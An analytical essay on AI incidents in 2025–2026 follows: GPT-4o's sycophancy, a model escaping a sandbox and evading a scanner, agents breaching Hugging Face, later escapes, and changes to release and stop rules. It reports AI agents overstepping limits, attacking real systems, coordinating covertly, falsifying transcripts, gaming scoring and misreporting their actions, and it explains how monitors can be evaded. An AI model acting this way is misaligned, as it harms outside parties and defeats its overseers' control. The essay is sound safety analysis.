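### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of giving good answers. It flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

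OpenAI published an account of the decision a week later. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a small number of users had tried the update and liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the testers, who in effect had to prove that something was wrong, had only their impression to offer. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

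OpenAI staff changed the model's instructions within about two days and began restoring the previous version on April 28. They concluded that the update's extra training reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was a likely cause because it weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Williams and Carroll had shown the year before, with simulated users, how such a reward can go wrong. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavioral concerns even when it could not measure them precisely.

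The repair seems to have reduced sycophancy. In OpenAI's tests that August, prompts designed to elicit sycophancy did so 14.5% of the time with GPT-4o and under 6% of the time with GPT-5. Later, however, replies that encouraged emotional dependence, a related failure that may also please the user, more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### The long-running model

The long-running model of 2026 failed before the public could use it, when OpenAI had given access to a limited number of its staff. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

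The model escaped from a sandbox to post its work on GitHub, which did no visible damage. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the same programming challenge had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. Because other researchers benefited when the model broke its instructions, those instructions can easily seem less important than they were. In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner blocked it, it got around the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

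Besides fixing the specific flaws, OpenAI looked at why the model broke its limits. Staff found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept the model within its limits for longer. They also turned the model's failures into tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When they replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

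In one of these low-severity failures, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model tried without good reason to access machines that belonged to other employees, and failed. The low-severity label may be right if the worst result would have been a few hours of lost work. But the model did not stop itself in either case, and OpenAI did not say how much harm either attempt could have done if it had succeeded.

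OpenAI published this account on July 20 and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff found evidence that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's account of the long-running model does not connect it with the research model that led the attack, so the claim about restored access may well be true. But OpenAI had trained both models to persist, and the lessons it had learned about persistent models in one part of the company did not protect it in another. It was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents but did not extend that monitoring to the tests in which the attack began.

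### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between July 11 and July 13 agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied four private collections of source code. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model did most of the damage.

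Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on their improvised message board took part. The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task.

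OpenAI had received warnings for more than six weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out the internal server where they had built the board. The next day, security staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server.

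The staff rebuilt the server, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came into service, and soon had a new message board. The fix was a patch that closed particular routes, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and a tendency to look for ways around them. The leaders of the response did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen agents using one in May.

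The June 27 decision is the best evidence of normalization in the published record, because staff saw a departure from what they intended and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A more innocent explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. If so, staff misread an unfamiliar event rather than ignoring a kind of warning they had grown used to. To determine which happened, an investigator would need to know whether the same staff had dismissed similar alerts before, and what reasons they gave.

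The failure to connect the May sighting with the July response fits structural secrecy better than normalization, because the people who saw the agents in May worked in different teams from those who led the response in July.

OpenAI then took more than 11 days to notice the new escape. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the cause.

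According to the technical report's timeline, agents were still extending their control of OpenAI's own systems at 16:35 that day, four and a half hours after the alert sounded at 12:03. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests, informed Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21. It shut down work with the whole family of research models by July 23 but found another copy running on July 29.

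### The August pause and the September escape

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking ability in Astra was another reason for the pause. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

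These measures caused delays and used computing time, and a company that saw the breach as routine would have had little reason to take them. However, OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest run resumed on August 28.

On September 20, just over three weeks later, a research model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, until staff stopped it by hand. OpenAI explained that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to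 NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

David Robinson reported the same delay in his resignation essay, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* in the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻. He used it as evidence that OpenAI's defenses had failed again soon after the company strengthened them. OpenAI's own explanation supports his factual account.

OpenAI's August rule gave responders 30 minutes to clear a severe alert before pausing the activity. This alert was correct, and if OpenAI classed it as severe, which seems likely for a breach of network isolation, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner.

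Staff seem to have expected a machine to stop the run, and when it didn't, some of them took this as a sign that the run might not need stopping. They don't appear to have decided that an escape was acceptable, but the effect was similar to a shift in the burden of proof. The run continued while people worked out whether they had grounds to stop it, although under the written rule it should have stopped unless someone could clear it.

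OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* gives a consistent date, reporting that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the models in July and September, so the new measure strengthened a protection that had already failed. IT之家 describes several layers of isolation and quotes OpenAI as accepting that it cannot rely on sandboxes alone.

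In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it must check whether its job still has permission to continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system does not rely on the job's own code to obey, and that it blocks all output if Control Room itself fails. After a stop order, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. The Insider adds that the monitor can give this order itself, which would fix the fault that left staff waiting in September.

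### How the response times compare

The published times show a much larger improvement in noticing escapes than in stopping them:

| Episode | From escape to alert | From alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| First escape, May 26 | One team noticed around the same time | About 40 days, until OpenAI took the server offline |
| Escape that led to the breach, July 8 | More than 11 days | More than 4 hours |
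| Replay of the July events with new monitoring | About 30 minutes | Not tested |
| Escape of September 20 | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

The May figure in the middle column flatters OpenAI, because weeks passed before anyone with the authority to act understood the failure.

The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI had improved the monitor with the July attack in mind. Its result also depends on which escape OpenAI measured from. Business Today reports that the monitor raised its alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But according to the technical report, agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before they exposed any of Hugging Face's data. Business Today's figures fit better with a later escape, on the night of July 9. If OpenAI measured from that escape, agents had already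 been online for more than a day when it happened.

In September, by contrast, the monitor caught an escape that nobody had staged. This is only one case, but a fall from more than 11 days to 15 minutes is too large to dismiss as a change of definition. Much of the improvement came from using monitors more widely, since OpenAI already had capable monitors of agents' reasoning before July but had not run them on these tests.

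Detection may not stay this fast. The monitors examine a model's written reasoning along with its actions, and in July the agents stated their plans very openly. Research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, which may help if the written reasoning becomes less reliable.

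The two and a half hours in September include the decision to stop, while Control Room's 35 seconds start after that decision, so the two times aren't comparable. Suppose a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert, a person starts reviewing it three minutes later and needs the full 30 minutes to decide, and Control Room then takes 35 seconds. The agent would have nearly 49 minutes before it was stopped, with Control Room accounting for about 1% of that time. An automatic order from the monitor would remove the 33 minutes between the alert and the decision, but only if OpenAI trusts the monitor enough to accept that it may interrupt expensive work by mistake.

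*Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, repeats The Register's question about how much damage a rogue agent could do in 35 seconds. At the pace of the July attack, it could probably do little. About 26 minutes passed between the first exposure of Hugging Face's data and when its credentials appeared on the agents' message board. A two-and-a-half-hour delay would have been far too long at that stage, and a faster model would leave even less time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or done so by mistake.

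### Anthropic's incidents

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's public admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken into the systems of three real organizations, during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, and that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems.

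Anthropic had some warning that its models could escape a sandbox. According to thezvi, an earlier Mythos model had done so in an exercise that told it to try. Anthropic later learned that models with such abilities could reach real targets if staff made a mistake in setting up a test.

Anthropic's response resembled OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident. If that incident happened after Anthropic's repairs, it is a recurrence and evidence against the repairs. If it happened earlier and Anthropic found it by searching old records, it is a sign of better detection.

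The order of the disclosures suggests that companies may learn from each other's failures, as the airlines in Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's study did. After OpenAI's admission, every developer that ran hacking tests had a reason to check its own records. The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Anthropic might have found its incidents anyway.

Anthropic's disclosures also weaken explanations that depend on OpenAI's culture alone. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Either several companies have drifted in the same way, perhaps because of competition, or they train and test models by similar methods that fail in similar ways.

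### Whether the failures share a cause

The evidence that OpenAI was learning from failure is that it detected the September escape within minutes, the escape did far less harm than the one in July, and the company twice accepted costly pauses. The evidence that it was growing used to failure is that agents got out again ten weeks after the breach, and staff again hesitated after an alert. How much the September escape counts against OpenAI depends on whether it had the same cause as the one in July.

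The July agents exploited previously unknown faults in a piece of software, while the September model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's own settings, so no repair to that software would have prevented the September failure. But in both cases an agent reached the internet without permission. Under that broader description, September was a recurrence, and the escapes of May and the GitHub post belong to the same series.

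OpenAI's investigation gives good reason to prefer the broader category. In a training run that contributed to the July model, agents increasingly tried to find ways around their environment, especially when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Some completed their tasks this way and were rewarded, which made the behavior more likely. Impossible tasks made it worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The long-running model also kept looking for a way out when earlier models gave up. It is less clear why the September model sought an outside chatbot, so a shared cause is likely in that case but not established.

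If training caused the incidents, better containment will not be enough to prevent more. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents to continue as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. OpenAI seems to agree in part, since it has begun rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. These changes target causes, unlike the server rebuild in early July.

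Tests of Astra have given conflicting results on whether such changes worked. In OpenAI's own test, which resembles the July failure, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden shortcut in more than half of its attempts and Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite pattern in a different test. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

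Both results came from tests without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Perhaps OpenAI patched the failure it had seen and left a related one. Or Astra may have attacked because it saw that the targets were not real, a point that 华尔街见闻 reports it often made in its reasoning. Neither explanation is very reassuring. A model whose conduct depends on whether it thinks a situation is real could do great harm if it guesses wrong.

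Unclear instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI describes earlier AISI tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet, one of which was to reuse a credential that another lab's agent had left exposed. AISI noted that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. Unclear instructions would be easier to fix than a tendency learned in training, but they cannot explain what happened in July, when some agents recognized in their reasoning that they were probably acting without authorization and carried on.

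The human responses have a more obvious common cause. In both June and September, a monitor raised an alert and a person looked at it, but the activity continued because it was not clear that anyone had to stop it. OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule between the two events to solve this problem, but the problem recurred in the first publicly visible test of the rule. Control Room is a better fix because it can act without waiting for anyone to interpret a rule. However, it also makes OpenAI more dependent on its monitor, which often rated unfamiliar failures too low in earlier tests.

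How much a recurrence should count depends on how far monitoring has improved and how many agents were running. During the July tests, OpenAI had security tools in place but did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning, so it may have missed earlier escapes. According to CNews, agents took over a dormant German website in the spring, and the public learned of it only in September. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Without a similar figure for September, nobody can say whether escapes had become rarer for a given amount of use.

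### How far OpenAI's own reports can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present itself as a company that learns. Its admissions, including those about the June 27 decision, the sighting in May and the confusion in September, are the most credible part, because it had little to gain from inventing them. But their wording varied. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 said that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while one passage of its blog post from the same day said they "should have".

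Claims about what would have happened deserve more caution. OpenAI reported that its current monitors would have caught the July attack more than a day in advance, and that its product safeguards can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. Both claims rest on tests OpenAI ran itself after it knew what had gone wrong, though they may be correct. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions it gave the agents, without which outsiders can't judge how much those instructions contributed.

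The independent investigation supports much of OpenAI's account of the attack but complicates two parts of it. OpenAI called the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's post also describes this aim, so the accounts differ in emphasis. The difference matters for the fix, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has them and is trying to disguise how it got them.

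The other difference concerns the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had seen affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use. The two statements may refer to different records, but if they don't, some of the evidence about agents' behavior is less reliable than OpenAI believed.

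The investigation was also too narrow to test for normalization. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to July 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. As a result, no one independent of OpenAI has examined why staff let the test continue on June 27 or why they resumed testing on July 7, the decisions that would best show whether OpenAI's standards had fallen.

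Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in July, and before this investigation came out, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask what motives drove a model's behavior and how training and deployment produced them. To detect normalization, they would also have to ask the staff who saw the warnings similar questions.

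## Whether release rules have tightened or loosened

Outsiders rarely see how AI companies decide whether to continue a test or release a model, but the companies publish rules for these decisions, and anyone can see how the rules have changed. Barkett and colleagues propose examining whether the revisions follow safety information or competitive events, and what the revisions say. If companies are learning, capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which a company requires safeguards) should end up "qualified or strengthened". If normalization is occurring, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become entrenched. The paper leaves this test to future research.

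### How to code the revisions

Researchers would split each version of a policy into separate commitments and match them with those in the previous version. For each commitment that changed, they would record whether it became stricter or looser, what reason the company gave, and what had happened in the weeks before. Those judging strictness should not know the dates, because someone who knows that a rival had just released a model may read a vague change as a loosening meant to keep up with that rival.

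OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal-compliance document from May 2026, says that a risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Because of the word "may", a researcher coding the rules would have to count this as a permission, even if OpenAI always carries out the assessment.

A company may loosen a rule because new tests show that a risk is smaller than it feared, which is learning rather than normalization. But the test could also count normalization as learning, because it uses the word "qualified," and a qualified threshold can be a weaker one. Read generously, the test would count almost any change to a threshold as learning.

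The timing of a revision is also weak evidence that competition drove it, because rivals release models so often. Suppose they release important models once every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given date is then 1 − e^(−30/21), or about 76%, so about three-quarters of revisions would follow a rival's release within 30 days even if companies ignored each other. Even if every revision driven by competition followed such a release, finding one would multiply the odds that competition drove the revision by only about 1.3. The content of a change and the reason for it are better evidence than its date.

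Companies also publish many changes at once, so a single revision can tighten some rules and loosen others. Researchers should therefore judge each commitment separately. They should also compare every version with a fixed outside standard, because a series of small concessions can look harmless if they compare each version only with the one before it. One candidate is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes a process in which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and are prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing.

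The table covers five changes to rules and one decision to withhold a model:

| Change | Before | After | Stated or reported reason | Events nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 15, 2025 | Persuasion, autonomy and nuclear risks among the tracked risks | Persuasion handled elsewhere, autonomy and nuclear risks on a research list, and a clause on rivals' releases | Lessons from testing, experts and use | Reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews |
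| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 24, 2026 | A pause in development if safeguards are inadequate | No pause without a significant lead over competitors | To avoid slowing development | OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5 |
| OpenAI's research controls, August 18, 2026 | Monitoring of high-risk internal use and major training runs | Monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | The July attack and OpenAI's finding about Astra on August 7 |
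| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, September 28, 2026 | No general requirement for a safety case | Safety documentation that "should be required" before a training run continues | OpenAI's "current learnings" about training | The escape of September 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28, 2026 | Release planned for October | Release canceled | More deception and overstepping than in GPT-6 Astra | The escape of September 20 and Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 |
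| OpenAI's stage reviews, November 18, 2026 | Safeguards tied to two capability thresholds | A safety review before internal use and another before public release | The Hugging Face attack | California's lawsuit of November 16 |

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set up a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the beta's rule that the group sends its reports to the company's leadership and board at the same time, and that leadership decides. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* largely kept this arrangement. The group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

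OpenAI was already working on the revision that February and said it drew on real-world testing, expert feedback and new research (OpenAI, 2025). The reports of shortened safety reviews came later, so they cannot explain why the company began the revision, although it may have added particular clauses at any time before April.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes changes that both tightened and loosened its rules. The company added reports on how well its safeguards work and made AI self-improvement a separate category. But it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, leaving it to other policies, and moved autonomy, nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics.

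OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria direct effort toward the dangers that OpenAI can best prepare for. They also put the burden of proof on anyone who raises an unfamiliar danger, because a risk that nobody can yet measure can at most be listed for further research, however severe it might be. The criteria are also hard to meet for harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence.

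The clause on rivals is the change Barkett and colleagues designed their test to find. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

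The argument for this clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help. The argument fails for accidents, because an agent that escapes from OpenAI does its own damage regardless of what a rival has released. OpenAI did not distinguish between misuse and accidents when it announced the clause.

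The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to its least careful rival. Each adjustment could barely change overall risk, but a series of them could lower the standard a long way, as the "low severity" precedents did in the stolen password example. However, OpenAI has promised to announce every adjustment, so outsiders could at least count them.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. They found that the framework calls for only a small minority of AI risks to be evaluated and allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems.

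OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, but its leadership decides what is sufficient and can reject the advisory group's recommendation. The rule therefore requires OpenAI to judge the risks before release but does not ensure that it judges them well.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's revision is easier to classify, because the new rule depends on competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If every developer adopted this rule, only a developer with a significant lead would ever pause, so nobody would pause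 in a close race. The UK government's description of good practice does not make pausing conditional on a lead over competitors.

To present the change as learning about risk, a company would need evidence that the danger has become smaller. A defender could argue that a careful company that pauses alone will hand the lead to less careful ones. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the danger has decreased.

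Even so, a competitive motive does not prove normalization in Vaughan's sense. NASA's engineers came to believe that O-ring erosion was safe, whereas a company that thinks a pause would be safer, but decides against pausing alone because it would fall behind its rivals, has made a deliberate trade-off. Barkett and colleagues' test would give the same result for both, although the remedies differ. Better investigation of failures might have corrected NASA's belief, but it would not reduce the pressure a company faces from rivals.

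### OpenAI's tightening after the breach

OpenAI's rules have moved in the other direction since August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connected the planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework with evidence that Astra was approaching the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The breach and the evidence about Astra are both information about safety, so the August changes fit what we would expect if OpenAI is learning.

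Part of this tightening came from a rule that already existed. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with Critical capability, which could open entirely new routes, also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra before it was sure that the model had reached that level.

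But the July attack exposed a gap in the framework. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the research model that did most of the damage was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework's rule on safeguards during development did not cover this model because OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical. OpenAI closed part of this gap by extending its monitoring to models at Sol's level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

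### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions. It had also become less likely to slack off when a task was difficult. OpenAI therefore had to choose between persistence and restraint, the same conflict behind several of its failures that year. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that escaped on September 20.

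The decision is good evidence of a stricter standard. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even though it expected each to misbehave more than the model before it, but this time a decline in alignment stopped the release. The company also gave up a product while its main rival, Anthropic, was doing well. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear edge among the most capable models.

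The 2025 framework does not track deceiving users or exceeding instructions as risks, so it did not require OpenAI to withhold the model on these grounds. But OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update to block launches over behavioral concerns, and it seems to have kept that promise here.

A less flattering explanation is that the model would have been a poor product. Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. A company might drop such a product without any special concern for safety. OpenAI also lost fairly little by skipping this release, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base.

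### Safety cases

On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. It was still working on a framework to make the guidelines standard practice.

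Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. Having several vetoes helps only if the reviewers judge independently. If three independent reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a fatal gap, all three would miss it one time in eight. If they relied on the same misleading summary, all three might miss it half the time.

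The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to care about safety, but it could also give them a reason to keep quiet about a failure, as Edmondson's work on blame suggests. OpenAI would therefore need to reward them for reporting problems as well as for avoiding them.

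Some of the guidelines would make the evidence more reliable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should limit how often a model can recognize that it is being tested before its training must stop, and should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not require a safety case for internal use or public release. thezvi was unsure they would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

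### Release by default and release on evidence

The burden of proof can fall on either side in a staged release. Under release by default, a model moves to the next group of users on schedule unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Barkett and colleagues recommend release on evidence, in which a model stays with its current users until people who are not responsible for the launch judge it safe enough. They also recommend recording staff objections and replying to them in writing.

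Release by default and release on evidence lead to different decisions when evidence is thin. Suppose a company runs 500 tests for a serious kind of sabotage and finds none. Under release by default, it releases the model because it has no evidence of danger. By the rule of three, however, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or one in 167. If the company's limit is one in 1,000, release on evidence would require about 3,000 clean tests, or a good argument that the model cannot reach anything it could sabotage. The drawback is that a safe model would have to wait too.

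The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra does not show which procedure OpenAI follows, because tests had found faults in the model and either procedure could have stopped it. The August hold on OpenAI's largest training run is better evidence, since the company was waiting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security. It held back the run partly because it lacked evidence of safety, as release on evidence requires.

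In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more general system that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

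As 日本時事新聞 explains, internal deployment at OpenAI gives a model access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing it, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying past coding sessions. Before public release, they run more tests, bring in outside testers for the most capable models, and check the alerts from internal use for changes in behavior.

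OpenAI has put some features of release on evidence into practice, while others remain promises:

| Feature | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety review before each stage | In force, by OpenAI's account |
| Automatic stop if a model in research reaches the internet | In force, by OpenAI's account |
| Investigation of any failed safeguard, with or without harm | OpenAI's stated policy |
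| Safety case before a training run continues | A guideline that OpenAI has begun to apply |
| A veto for each of several senior leaders | Part of the same guideline, though some of these leaders answer for the run |
| Safety case before internal use or public release | Outside the guidelines |
| Final decision by people who do not answer for the launch | Missing from the 2025 framework, which leaves the decision to leadership |
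| Proof of safeguards at thresholds shared by all developers | A proposal |

The policy on failed safeguards matters more than its place in the table suggests, because it covers near misses.

The greatest weakness is the lack of independence. Under the November system, the Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage, but OpenAI does not describe its review as compulsory. The board committee's oversight is useful only if the committee learns of a bad decision in time to reverse it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argued that the outside assessors have less access than Altman promised.

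Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed the shared thresholds on November 30. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. Common rules would address the pressure behind Anthropic's change by ensuring that a careful company did not lose ground to its rivals. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the rules.

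It also relies heavily on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold that requires its developer to prove anything.

### Flexible rules and actual practice

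Developers can reply that good safety rules should change. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and expects to keep updating it as it learns. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this view, since a company that never relaxed a rule would have kept the ineffective cap on text length.

This reply is strongest when the company can cite the finding that justified a change. OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 framework gave general criteria for which risks to track but cited no evidence that persuasion by AI had become less dangerous. The shorter safety reviews present a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance". If automated tests find the same faults as slower ones, shorter reviews are an improvement.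 OpenAI could check by running both on the same model and publishing what each missed.

The test also has no category for legal and political pressure. OpenAI published its stage reviews two days after California sued it. The company had probably started preparing the document before the lawsuit, and it attributed the changes to the July attack. Still, a company facing lawsuits has reason to publish stricter rules whether or not its staff have learned anything.

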